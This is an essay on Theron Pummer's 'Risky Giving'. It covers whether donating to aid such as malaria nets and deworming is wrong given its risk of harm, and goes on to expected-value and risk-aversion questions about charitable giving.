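# Theron Pummer's "Risky Giving" and expected value in charitable giving

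## Singer's case for giving and the objection that aid can harm

*Risky Giving* is a short essay by the moral philosopher Theron Pummer about whether donating to overseas aid might be wrong because it can harm people as well as help them. Pummer concludes that giving to at least some charities is not wrong. He first published the essay on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog in 2014 or 2015 (he writes there that five years have passed since the paper he is discussing, which he dates to 2010 in the later version). He largely rewrote it for *The Philosophers' Magazine* in 2016. On the blog he argues mostly from how small the risk of harm is, and in the magazine mostly from who bears that risk.

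In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Pummer recalls reading Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 2002 and starting to give to charities like Oxfam. In 2011 he pledged 10 percent of his lifetime earnings through Giving What We Can, one of the two organisations whose charity rankings he relies on in "Risky Giving".

### Singer's argument

Pummer reduces Singer's 1972 argument for giving to two premises. The ethical premise is that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when we could do so without giving up anything "nearly as morally significant". The empirical premise is that we can do this by giving to effective charities that help people in extreme poverty. It follows that not giving is wrong. Singer supports the ethical premise with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. You are walking past, and the only way to save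 the child is to rush in and ruin your clothes and shoes. Almost everyone agrees that walking on would be wrong, and the obvious explanation is that clothes are trivial compared with a child's life.

Singer accepts consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it fails to bring about the best available outcome. On this view, keeping your spare kidney is wrong if the world would go better with it in a stranger's body. Non-consequentialists hold that outcomes matter morally but are not all that matters. Most of them believe in moral options, which are permissions to do less than what would produce the best outcome, so you may keep the kidney. Most also believe in moral constraints, which rule out some acts, such as stealing your kidney for the stranger, even when those acts would produce the best outcome.

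When outcomes are uncertain, consequentialists usually rank acts by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1/300 chance of saving 300 people has an expected value of one life. Pummer doesn't use the term in either version of the essay, but the magazine version uses the phrase "likely to be best overall" in a similar way.

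Singer's argument does not need consequentialism, and Pummer thinks this is one of its most impressive features. Singer leaves "nearly as morally significant" vague on purpose, so that readers can fill it in from their own moral theory. A non-consequentialist can count a heavy personal cost as nearly as significant as a stranger's death, and then the premise does not require giving until you are poor yourself. The same reader can count theft as that significant, and then the premise does not require robbing the rich for charity. (On the blog Pummer quotes a weaker wording from the same 1972 paper, under which the sacrifice of anything "morally significant" at all is enough to cancel the duty.)

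Because readers can interpret the phrase differently, the empirical premise has to rule out whatever each reader takes it to cover. Someone who counts harming people as nearly as significant as letting them die needs to know that a donation will not harm anybody, or at least not in a way that violates the constraint against harming people.

### Wenar's objection

The philosopher Leif Wenar (2011), in *Poverty Is No Pond*, lists ways in which aid can leave a poor person worse off. It may strengthen the autocrats, warlords and corrupt officials who have power over that person. A project may draw people away from a livelihood that supported them, or train them for jobs that do not exist. Large amounts of aid can raise prices, reduce employment and weaken public services. A government that receives this much aid may delay reforms and answer to foreigners more than to its own citizens. Wenar also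 lists ethnic antagonism and lost self-esteem. Even a project that helps on the whole may harm some people in these ways.

He also offers a replacement for Singer's pond example. You give cash to a stranger who, along with other strangers paid by other people, may try to save some children who have fallen into a lake. To reach the water, these rescuers apparently have to push through a crowded rave on a pier with no railings. The example illustrates two objections to giving, that the donor does not know whether the money will save anyone and that the rescuers may knock somebody into the lake on the way.

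Pummer thinks the complaint about knowledge still applies to very many charities, but no longer to the best ones. Wenar had written that outside audits of aid organisations checked their finances but not their results. By the time of the blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell was examining results in depth, and GiveWell and Giving What We Can agreed on the merits of charities that hand out malaria nets and deworming pills. Neither could say exactly how much it costs to save a life, but a rough range is enough to act on.

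The complaint about harm is more serious because a donor can make particular people worse off than if the donor had done nothing. At the pond, the worst you can do is allow harm, since walking on leaves the child as badly off as if you had never come by. A consequentialist can subtract the harm a donor does from the good and conclude that the donor should give if enough good remains, but a non-consequentialist cannot simply subtract. In the magazine, Pummer says that failing to save a drowning child is wrong, but pulling a child off her tricycle and drowning her is worse, and that drowning one child while rescuing another is not morally the same as doing neither. A person who accepts a constraint against harming can therefore accept Singer's ethical premise and still deny the empirical one, arguing that giving involves something nearly as significant as the suffering it prevents.

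In 2024 Wenar broadened his criticism to effective altruism, the movement of people who try to find and fund whatever does the most good per dollar. According to Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, a court had just sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who was the movement's best-known donor. In his WIRED essay "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", Wenar proposed putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial too. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew published a reply on his blog, which Schliesser calls "rather sensible". Chris Bertram, who writes for the same site as Schliesser, shared the reply and remarked that people were sharing Wenar's piece without soberly assessing it. Whatever Bankman-Fried's crimes reveal about the movement, they don't change the question about nets and pills, where the older list of harms still needs an answer.

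### How small a risk is small enough

On the blog, Pummer starts from a reply to Wenar by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead grants that some aid, such as aid to regions overrun by corrupt warlords, may involve harms that a constraint forbids. He contrasts this with technical help for a deworming programme in India, which might pull workers out of private firms, create bad incentives or replace some government effort. Those losses should be weighed against the gains, but the help violates nobody's rights.

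Pummer adds a point about size. The risk of significant harm from a top-ranked charity seems fairly small, and in his view no plausible constraint forbids imposing a fairly small risk on some people when doing so will, with a high degree of certainty, substantially benefit others. (The condition about certainty is easy to read past. Pummer does not say on the blog whether a small chance of a much larger benefit would justify the same risk.)

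Philosophers mostly state constraints for cases in which everyone knows what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the resulting puzzle: if killing an innocent person is always wrong, is it also wrong to do something that has a minuscule chance of killing one? The strictest answer forbids any act that carries any risk of harm. Pummer rejects this answer because every act carries some risk, so every act would be wrong. He gives the example of blinking, which is permissible even if some butterfly effect causes an avalanche that hits a town in the Alps. A workable constraint therefore has to tolerate some risk, and the remaining question is how much.

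Pummer offers an example rather than a number. A parent drives six hours on the freeway to give her nine-year-old son a fun weekend at Disneyland. She also brings his infant sister, who is too young to enjoy it, and she knows that a crash could kill both children. Most of us think she does nothing wrong, partly because the risk is fairly small. Pummer then wagers that a $50 donation to the charity Deworm the World, enough to treat 100 children, carries a risk of economic harm comparable to the risk of death on that drive. If the parent may take her risk for a weekend of fun, presumably a donor may take the risk of economic harm for the health of 100 children.

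The comparison favors Wenar's side in some respects. The parent risks her children's lives, while the donor risks somebody's income. The baby also bears a risk and gets nothing for it, like many of the people Wenar has in mind.

But the parent driving her children to Disneyland has the authority to accept risks on their behalf, and she shares the danger. Neither is true of a donor to an aid project that might put a worker overseas out of a job, and the donor has not asked that worker's permission. Someone who drives alone to Disneyland also endangers other people on the road for fun, with no authority over them, and few would call that wrong. But most of those people drive too, and they benefit from a general permission to impose such risks on each other. The worker overseas imposes no matching risk on the donor. The example therefore shows that we may sometimes impose small risks on people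 who have not agreed to them, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a donor may put the worker's job at risk.

Freeway deaths are easy to count, but the figure for harm from deworming is a guess. Pummer gives two reasons for guessing low. Deworming has documented economic benefits, because people without worms find it easier to get to work and school, and governments in many of these places were unlikely to pay for treatment anyway. When a reader commented that the analysis was far from complete, Pummer asked for evidence of how big the harm was. That is a fair request, but Pummer's low estimate needs evidence too.

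Even if treating 100 children justifies the risk of giving $50, treating 10,000 may not justify the risk of giving $5,000, because risk may not grow in proportion to the gift. Pummer doubts that even a full year of everyone's donations to a deworming charity imposes much risk, but other kinds of aid might. For those, someone could hold that imposing a risk at or above some threshold, R, breaks the constraint even if the benefits grow proportionately.

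A donor may make a donation that saves 1,000 lives and imposes a risk of 0.25R, and may repeat it every three months. Over a year, these donations save 4,000 lives and impose a total risk of R. Yet a single annual donation with the same total effects is wrong. It is hard to believe that the payment schedule could determine whether the giving is permissible. Pummer says he intends this only as a complication worth flagging, not as a convincing objection.

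Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that this problem is general. A theory that decides whether a risky act is absolutely forbidden by looking at that act alone cannot give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others, and also treat morally equivalent acts alike, because permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one. Lee-Stronach still accepts constraints, and argues that the proof does not apply to versions with a less orthodox decision rule.

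A simpler solution comes from a debate about whether to shoot a skier who is about to set off a fatal avalanche, perhaps on purpose and perhaps not. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that a threshold causes no such dilemmas if the constraint rests on what each person is entitled to object to. If each of the four donations endangers a different village, nobody faces a risk above 0.25R, and merging the donations changes nothing for anyone. If one village bears all four risks, its people can object to the series just as they can to the lump sum. In both cases, what matters is how much risk each person faces, however the payments are divided.

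### The paralysis argument

Pummer's example of blinking is a problem for someone who forbids all risk. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that moderate non-consequentialists, who weigh risks but give harm some extra weight, should also do as little as possible.

Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly alters the traffic, which alters the timing of other people's days, and a difference of a few milliseconds can determine which of some 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. With enough small delays, the trip changes who comes to exist. Some of the people born as a result will cause fatal accidents, while some who would have caused fatal accidents will never be born. Over generations, the trip may lead to hundreds or thousands of deaths and prevent hundreds or thousands of others.

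The driver has no reason to expect more harm than benefit. But on standard non-consequentialist views, reasons against doing harm outweigh reasons to benefit, so the rescues do not offset the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for $1. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. They say that on those views you ought not to roll.

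Suppose, for illustration, that a life saved counts as +1, a death you merely allow as −1, and a death you cause as −3. Driving has an even chance of +1 or −3, which averages −1, while sitting still has an even chance of +1 or −1, which averages zero. The +1 is the same in both cases because, as MacAskill and Mogensen argue separately, a benefit you allow is worth about as much as one you bring about. Over thousands of indirect effects, the difference becomes too large for a carton of milk to outweigh. MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as absurd, not as a reason to sit still, and ask what the non-consequentialist should give up to avoid it.

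Over a long enough run, the chance that a donation leads to somebody's death is not small. This is a problem for Pummer's answer on the blog, which relies on the risk being fairly small. The risk is especially high for gifts that save lives, since whoever saves a child is indirectly responsible for everything the child goes on to do, and for the child's descendants.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider a reply, taken from James Lenman, that we should disregard effects nobody could foresee. They answer that no sensible line separates foreseeable effects from the rest. If the line is a fixed probability, a person who may press a button with a just-negligible chance of killing one stranger may also press it when a million people face the same chance. Nor can we disregard effects because they depend on other people's free choices. A dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator does wrong, even though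 the dictator does the killing and would have bought them elsewhere. This matters for aid because many of the harms on Wenar's list come about through the actions of warlords and officials.

Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints apply only to harms we intend or use as a means. Buying milk would then violate no constraint even if it led to a crash in the next century, because the buyer neither intends the crash nor uses it as a means. The charities would violate none either, since their harms are side effects. But the same is true of running over one person on the way to rescuing five, which most believers in constraints think is wrong. Chappell suspects that remote harms seem exempt only because their victims are hard to picture, which would be a poor basis for a moral principle.

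MacAskill and Mogensen offer a drastic way to avoid the argument's conclusion: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". The argument sets long-run harms against short-run benefits, so the only acts it does not apply to are those that aim to improve the very long-term future, such as work to prevent human extinction. A gift to deworm children would be exempt only if the donor made it for the sake of the distant future.

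A reply with fewer drawbacks is based on each person's prospects before the act. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that reasons against doing harm have no extra weight when the behaviour raises nobody's risk of suffering harm, judged in advance. The drive to the supermarket seems to meet this condition, since it is as likely to save any given person from an accident as to cause their death in one.

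MacAskill and Mogensen had already argued against a similar idea, that an act is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. They imagine an ambulance with an on-board AI that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in town may have better odds of survival with the ambulance than without it, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it. The case seems less of a problem for Unruh's condition, because the ambulance arguably raises each resident's risk of being hit even though it lowers their risk of dying.

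If Unruh is right, the paralysis argument fails for ordinary life, but Wenar's objection to aid remains unanswered. The harms Wenar describes are mostly foreseeable. When money strengthens a particular warlord, the people under that warlord face a higher risk than before, and anyone who knows the region could have warned the donor. The constraint against harming therefore applies in full to these people, and it matters a great deal whether they also stand to gain from the aid.

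## When a donation may put people at risk

In the magazine version of *Risky Giving*, Pummer draws on a distinction from *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016) by the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland. Barry and Øverland argue that it can be acceptable to expose someone to a risk of harm as part of giving that same person a chance of a benefit, provided the person is likely to be better off on balance. Pummer calls this intrapersonal risk balancing. In interpersonal risk balancing, one person bears the risk and someone else gets the chance of a benefit. Many non-consequentialists find this harder to justify, even when the results are likely to be better overall.

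### The two drugs

Pummer explains the difference with two imaginary cases. In Risks to the Ill, 100 people each have a 20% chance of surviving an illness. The only way to get drug X to them is to put it in their water supply, which nobody else drinks from. The drug would raise each person's chance of survival to 90%, but it can also damage the liver, which adds a 10% chance of death, so the chance rises to 80% instead.

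In Risks to the Healthy, drug Y raises 100 ill people's chances of survival from 20% to 90% and has no side effects for them. But 100 healthy people drink the same water, and drug Y gives each of them a 10% chance of dying from liver damage.

The two drugs have the same expected net gain in lives, though Pummer does not add up the totals. Drug X raises the expected number of survivors from 20 to 80, a gain of 60. Drug Y raises it from 20 to 90 among the ill but lowers it by 10 among the healthy, so the net gain is also 60. The expected number of deaths from liver damage is ten in both cases. The cases differ only in who bears the risk, so someone who ranks acts only by expected lives saved has no reason to prefer one drug to the other.

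Drug X may still kill somebody who would have recovered without it. But before anyone drinks the water, every ill person has a reason to want the drug, since an 80% chance of survival is better than 20%. The healthy people have no such reason to want drug Y, so anyone who puts it in the water has to justify the risk to them by what other people gain.

Pummer says that interpersonal balancing seems "more morally problematic", but he does not say whether using drug Y would be wrong. He does reject the view that such balancing is always wrong, since, as he said on the blog, every act carries some risk to somebody. He thinks that the larger the risk and the worse the harm, the more good the act must be likely to do. He adds that some non-consequentialists may still want an absolute ban once the risks and harms are large enough.

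Pummer gives no figure in the essay for how much good is enough. In his 2023 book *The Rules of Rescue*, he considers an act with a 50% chance of saving 101 people and a 50% chance of killing 100. He says the act is wrong, even though its expected value is positive, at half a life saved. Drug Y can be expected to save seven ill people for every healthy person it kills, and his judgment about that act doesn't settle whether this is enough.

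People may also not want a treatment that is likely to benefit them. Suppose the ill people think it over and would rather go without drug X. Pummer says that giving it to them anyway may seem disrespectful, even though it would quadruple their chance of survival. But if 99 of them very much want the drug and one does not, he does not think that person has a veto, because almost every policy affects at least one person who would prefer otherwise. Giving the drug can be permissible if enough of the others want it and it does enough good.

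A donor therefore needs to know how much good a donation is likely to do overall, how far the people put at risk are also those who stand to benefit, how likely and serious the harms are, and whether the people affected want the aid despite its risks. A consequentialist needs to know only how much good the donation is likely to do overall.

### Malaria nets

Pummer applies these questions to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which distributed deworming tablets. He thinks giving to either involves relatively little risk of serious harm. For the people AMF reaches directly, he finds it plausible that the benefits are large enough to make the case purely intrapersonal.

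The case for nets is still strong. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists AMF as one of four charities and estimates that saving a life through AMF cost about $5,500 on average for grants from 2022 to 2024. Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* also includes AMF. The main evidence in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) is a review of 23 randomised trials. Across the five trials that compared deaths with and without nets, handing out nets cut deaths among children under five by about 17%.

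GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* covers a newer analysis of survey data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a net campaign than among those born just before it. The margin of error includes the possibility of no effect, so the trials remain the better evidence.

For Uganda, GiveWell estimates that $1 million protects about 89,000 young children for a year and prevents 294 deaths among them, so a year under a net has roughly a 1-in-300 chance of saving each child's life. Some of the harms fall on the same children. Nets can catch fire, and a child who avoids malaria early on may develop less immunity to it. GiveWell lowers its estimate of the benefit by 4% to account for lost immunity. It found two studies reporting injuries and deaths from net fires, but reasons that a serious problem would have come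 to light among the 2.5 billion nets distributed between 2004 and 2021. As with the liver damage from drug X, the people at risk also benefit, but the harms from nets are much smaller relative to the benefit.

Other harms may fall on people who gain little. Free nets can make people unwilling to buy them, which hurts net sellers. GiveWell does not consider the effect on private sales a major concern, though a seller might. Campaigns also take skilled staff away from other work.

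Pummer mentions the risk that people will fish with the nets and deplete fish stocks. GiveWell (2025) investigated this, partly in response to criticism, and estimates that between 0.1% and 0.5% of the people a campaign targets will fish with the nets at some point. It expects this to reduce the cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by less than 1% overall. But in rare "hot spots", which account for less than one in 200 distributions, nearly every household may fish with nets. In one survey on Lake Tanganyika, over 80% of households had done so. GiveWell guesses that a campaign in a hot spot loses about 60% of its cost-effectiveness, and thinks campaigns there may do more harm than good.

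About two thirds of that loss comes from families keeping the nets over their beds for less time. This reduces the benefit but leaves no one worse off than they would be without the campaign. The rest comes mostly from damage to the fishery. GiveWell's rough model of a hot spot with a million people, 165,000 of them under five, implies that the nets save about 265 young children from malaria and that the loss of fish kills 72 through malnutrition. For an average child under five, that is about a 1-in-620 chance that the campaign saves their life and a 1-in-2,300 chance that it kills them.

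If GiveWell's guesses are about right, the average young child is better off with the campaign, even in a hot spot. But a child whose parents use all their nets for fishing gets a poorer diet without the nets' protection against malaria, and a childless fisher may catch fewer fish and gain little. Families who refuse nets are still affected if the lake is depleted. There is little evidence on what these people would prefer, although GiveWell reports that local leaders in one hot spot supported the campaigns.

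### Benefits to the whole region

Many of the harms on Wenar's list can affect nearly everyone in a country, whether or not they sleep under a net. Pummer admits that it is harder to justify imposing these risks on people who have no chance of benefiting, but he replies that even people without nets have some chance. He cites research suggesting that fighting malaria and neglected tropical diseases has economic benefits that "extend to everyone within the country or broader geographic region". To the extent that each person's chance of benefit outweighs their risk of harm, the case is again purely intrapersonal.

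This is the weakest step in the essay, because a region can gain on average while some people in it lose. In a region of 100 workers, for example, a health programme might raise the incomes of 90 by $30 a year and lower the incomes of the other ten by $100. The average worker would gain $17. If nobody can tell in advance who the ten will be, every worker has good prospects and the balancing is intrapersonal. But if the ten are the people who sell nets, they can expect to lose, like the healthy people who drink drug Y.

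GiveWell relies mainly on two studies of twentieth-century campaigns that eradicated malaria, mostly by spraying DDT, and these studies do not show that everyone gains. In India, Cutler and colleagues found that men's consumption rose by 1.5% to 6.8% for every 10-percentage-point fall in malaria, while the effect for women was about zero. Bleakley's American sample included only white men. Fewer women had paid work at the time, and GiveWell assumes that women today gain about half as much as men. It reduces the estimated effect by 70%, partly for this reason and partly because neither study was a randomised trial.

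These gains also go to people who avoided malaria as children. GiveWell assumes that the gains begin about ten years after a child receives a net, when the child starts work, and that the child later shares them with a family. There is little evidence of similar gains for adults who are already working. GiveWell closely examined one trial of nets and productivity and did not find strong evidence of an effect, and a second trial appears to have found no effect. Adults do benefit in other ways. Families spend less on treating malaria, and fewer mosquitoes may mean less malaria even for people without nets. But a middle-aged trader with no children has much less to gain than Pummer's "everyone" suggests.

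The condition in Pummer's claim probably holds for most households with young children. For other people, a donor has to rely on the interpersonal justification that the risk to these people is small and the benefit to others is large. Nets plausibly meet that standard too because of the lives they save, and their effects on the regional economy add little to the justification.

### Deworming

The case for SCI, which later became the SCI Foundation and then Unlimit Health, depends more heavily on economic benefits. Well before the essay, GiveWell expressed less confidence in SCI's record of reducing worm infections in *Rethinking SCI's evidence of impact*. In August 2022 GiveWell removed SCI and three other deworming programmes from its list of top charities. One of the three belonged to Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, the charity in Pummer's comparison with the drive to Disneyland.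 According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell had begun to require a high likelihood of significant impact, and the results of deworming were too uncertain.

According to Giving What We Can's *Unlimit Health (formerly SCI Foundation)*, GiveWell had changed its criteria, not its view of the deworming programme, and it continued to support the charity from another fund. A $20.2 million grant that GiveWell recommended in January 2022 supported the charity's work through March 2025.

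The uncertainty still matters for Pummer's argument. GiveWell bases its estimate of deworming's effect on income on a single randomised trial, from a place with unusually many worms, and discounts the measured effect by 87% because it finds the size implausible. Pummer relied on these economic benefits on the blog as a reason to think that deworming does little economic harm, and in the magazine as a reason to think that people across the region stand to gain. If the benefits are this uncertain, they can offset less of the risk to people who never take the tablets.

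### Displaced spending and weaker governments

A donation can also change what other people pay for. In Uganda, GiveWell thinks there is a 40% chance that one of two large foreign funders, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative, would have paid for AMF's nets if AMF had not. It therefore lowers its estimate of the benefit by 32%. Each $1 million from AMF also uses about $47,000 worth of Ugandan government resources, such as staff time, which GiveWell guesses would otherwise have done about 6% as much good per dollar.

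Most of the displaced money in this estimate is therefore foreign aid, which can help somebody elsewhere. The government's share is small, and GiveWell subtracts it from the total. A non-consequentialist cannot simply do this, because the people who lose out may not be the people who benefit. For example, if a nurse spends a week handing out nets, some patients may miss their appointments while other people get the nets.

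The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Larry Temkin worry about a slower kind of harm. In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), Temkin draws on Deaton's criticism of development aid to argue that giving to charities and aid agencies may do more harm than good, because it can impose the views of the rich on the poor and weaken the incentive to build local institutions that answer to citizens. In a 2024 review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Igneski calls it a lost opportunity that Pummer did not consider more fully these political differences between saving someone from a pond and giving to charity.

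Under Pummer's test, this harm is partly intrapersonal, because the children whose lives the nets save will also live under the less accountable government. They are probably still better off. Adults who gain little from the nets have a stronger complaint.

In "Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism" (2019), William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, replied to an earlier version of Temkin's argument, saying that Temkin's evidence was too weak to support such conclusions about effective altruism. Evidence about aid as a whole is a poor guide to the few programmes that evaluators recommend, and health programmes have a better record than most. Deaton himself credits health campaigns with saving millions of lives in poor countries.

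This reply works well for the direct effects of nets, which researchers have tested in trials. The political effects were easier to dismiss when AMF was a minor funder. In 2026, GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* announced its largest grant ever, which it expects to pay for 92 million nets and prevent about 67,000 deaths. GiveWell will provide roughly two thirds of the funding for the DRC's net campaigns. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) lists among its main uncertainties that other funders may respond by cutting their own commitments.

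GiveWell expects that without the grant, roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have no mass campaign in this round. That is a strong reason to give the money now. But Deaton could reply that a government has little reason to budget for nets if foreigners keep paying for them, and comparing one round with and without the grant would not reveal an effect that builds up over decades. The view in Pummer's book would allow a donor worried about this to choose a safer charity, even one that helps people much less.

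## A certain benefit or a larger expected one

In section 5.7 of *The Rules of Rescue*, published seven years after *Risky Giving*, Pummer considers whether a donor should prefer a nearly certain benefit to a small chance of a much larger one. He did not discuss this in the earlier paper and had little need to, because he believed that gifts to the best charities are "very likely to prevent much more bad than they produce".

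### Four rescues

Pummer compares four cases. In Concentration, you have a 99% chance of saving one person, and you know who it is. In Closed Diffusion, you are also nearly certain to save one person, but it could be any one of 300, so each has about a 1/300 chance. In Open Diffusion, each person in a group has a separate small chance of being saved, so the number who survive isn't fixed. On average about ten do, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. In Risky Diffusion, you have a 1/300 chance of saving all 300 people in a group, and otherwise you save no one.

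Pummer thinks it matters little whether you can know in advance whom you will save, so your reason to help in Closed or Open Diffusion is about as strong as in Concentration. Risky Diffusion differs because you will almost certainly achieve nothing, even though each person has the same 1/300 chance as in Closed Diffusion and the average number of survivors is about one in both cases.

Suppose the group in the risky case has 600 people, and you must choose between a 1/300 chance of saving all of them and a 99% chance of saving one person. The gamble has an expected value of two lives, about twice that of the safer rescue. Pummer thinks you may take the safer rescue anyway, and perhaps that you must.

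He reverses this verdict if you can take enough separate gambles at once. Each gamble has a 299/300 chance of failing, so the chance that 300 independent gambles all fail is (299/300)^300, or about 37%. The table compares the gambles with the same number of safer rescues.

| Number of choices | Chance that every gamble fails | Average saved by gambling | Average saved by safer rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
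| 1 | 99.7% | 2 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 37% | 600 | 297 |
| 1,500 | 0.7% | 3,000 | 1,485 |

Concentration gives a 99% chance of saving somebody with one rescue, while it takes about 1,380 gambles to reach the same chance. Even with 1,500 gambles, there is about a 12% chance that two or fewer succeed, in which case the safer rescues would probably have saved more people. But hardly anyone would give up 1,500 expected lives to avoid that risk.

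### How certain an ordinary donor can be

Open Diffusion makes giving to a charity like AMF look almost as sure to save a life as pulling a child out of a pond. The near-certainty in that case comes from the average of ten survivors, not from spreading small chances over many people. If a donor pays for 300 nets and each has a 1/300 chance of saving a child's life, the donor saves one life on average but has about a 37% chance of saving no one.

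At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life, a donor who gives that much to AMF is in the position just described. Someone who gives $500 has about a 9% chance of saving anybody. A donor would have to give about $25,000 to have a 99% chance, and $55,000 to save ten lives on average. These probabilities assume that the children's chances are independent. A bad batch of nets can leave many children unprotected at once, which makes saving no one somewhat more likely.

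Most people who give to AMF are therefore in a less certain position than Open Diffusion suggests. If a high chance of failure excuses someone from taking a gamble, a donor with $500 might decline to buy nets and instead give the money to one poor family, which would almost certainly benefit a little. Pummer could reply that AMF's donors are certain to save many children between them. That seems right, but the reply counts all the donors' gambles together, and he would need a reason not to do the same in Risky Diffusion.

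### One chance in a billion

Pummer had raised a more extreme version of the problem in his 2020 review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. Pummer imagines a choice between certainly saving 100 people who are alive today and slightly reducing one such risk, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that preserving it is billions of times better than saving the 100 people. If it is two billion times better, the gamble is worth 200 lives in expectation, again twice as much as the certain benefit.

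Pummer says we may be reluctant to accept that we should take this gamble. But rejecting expected value theory would not be enough to avoid that conclusion, because many other views also recommend the gamble. He says we can avoid it only by giving up at least one innocent-looking principle about how to compare prospects. Otherwise, we should trade any chance of a finite good for any other chance, however tiny, of something sufficiently better. He leaves the problem unsolved and lists it among the questions philosophers urgently need to work on.

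Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show the drawbacks of each response to this problem. (On the blog, Pummer used philosopher Nick Beckstead's reply to Wenar.) Suppose you can save 100 people for sure, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving 200 instead. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and doubles the number of people. After about 2,100 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.

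Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it approves of every trade and prefers the final gamble to the original 100 lives. A theory that rejects one of the trades is timid, because it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining option is to approve of every trade but reject the final gamble. This means denying transitivity, the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

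People accept small risks for modest gains all the time, which counts against timidity, though it may sound like the least bad of these. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis gives the example of someone who stays at home and runs out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. One of Monton's reasons is Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, someone who maximizes expected value hands over the wallet, despite being almost sure the stranger is lying.

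Monton's cut-off is unlikely to help Pummer with Risky Diffusion, wherever it lies. A cut-off of one in a million, for example, would exclude the gamble on humanity's future but not a 1/300 chance of saving 600 people. Dividing a gift differently could also change the verdict, as it could with a threshold for permissible risk.

### May or must

Pummer's weaker claim, that you may take the near-certain rescue, is much easier to defend than the claim that you must. Beckstead and Thomas's paradox is about which prospects are better, and someone can agree that the gamble is better but deny that anybody has to take it, just as you may keep your spare kidney even if donating it would be better. In Pummer's terms, the requiring reasons, which tend to make an act morally required, favour the gamble, but there may also be permitting reasons, which can make it permissible to decline it.

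The permitting reason is less clear here. Avoiding surgery can permit you to keep your kidney, but a donor who chooses the safer option gives just as much as one who gambles. A defender of the safer option might appeal to the person it will almost certainly save, or to the donor's wish not to make a sacrifice that helps no one. Either reason would only have to make the safer choice reasonable, and would not have to outweigh the greater expected number of lives saved by the riskier one.

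If you must take the safer rescue, it is wrong to choose the option that saves twice as many people on average. One could argue for this by comparing what each person stands to gain. The one person has a 99% chance of being saved and each of the 600 has only a 1/300 chance, so the one has by far the strongest claim. But this argument would also favour the known person in Concentration over the ten expected survivors in Open Diffusion, although Pummer thinks it makes little difference whether we know whom we will save. Adding more gambles would not change the argument's conclusion either, because each person's chance would still be 1/300.

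The reversal makes more sense if the chance of saving somebody matters more than the number of people saved. But if it always mattered more, it would be wrong to choose a 1/300 chance of saving everyone on Earth over a 99% chance of saving one person. If saving enough people can justify accepting a lower chance of saving anyone, a defender of the requirement has to explain why 600 people are too few.

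### Risk aversion

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows a rational person to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For example, a cautious donor might weight each possible improvement by the square of its probability. A 99% chance of saving one person then counts as 0.98 lives, and a 1/300 chance of saving 600 people counts as less than 0.01. This donor would choose the gamble only if it could save more than 88,000 people.

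This calculation includes only what the donor's own gift achieves. For a donor who cares about how the whole world turns out, caution can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would reduce the world's value from 100 to 0. One gift would halve the chance of disaster, and another would add slightly more than one unit of value if no disaster happens. Both raise expected value by one unit. But for a donor who squares probabilities, the first gift is worth 1.97 units and the second only 0.98, because the first makes the worst outcome less likely.

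Someone who dislikes risk in this sense has a reason to fund protection against catastrophes, even though any one gift will probably make no difference. Buchak finds that a different attitude, a dislike of unknown probabilities, can favour the surer charity. Researchers can test bednets in trials, but estimates of the chance that a donation prevents a nuclear war are mostly guesswork.

Risk aversion also affects whether to split a donation. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to AMF or the deworming charity SCI. Mustafa thinks AMF is slightly better, but believes that each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money reduces the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, but slightly lowers the expected value.

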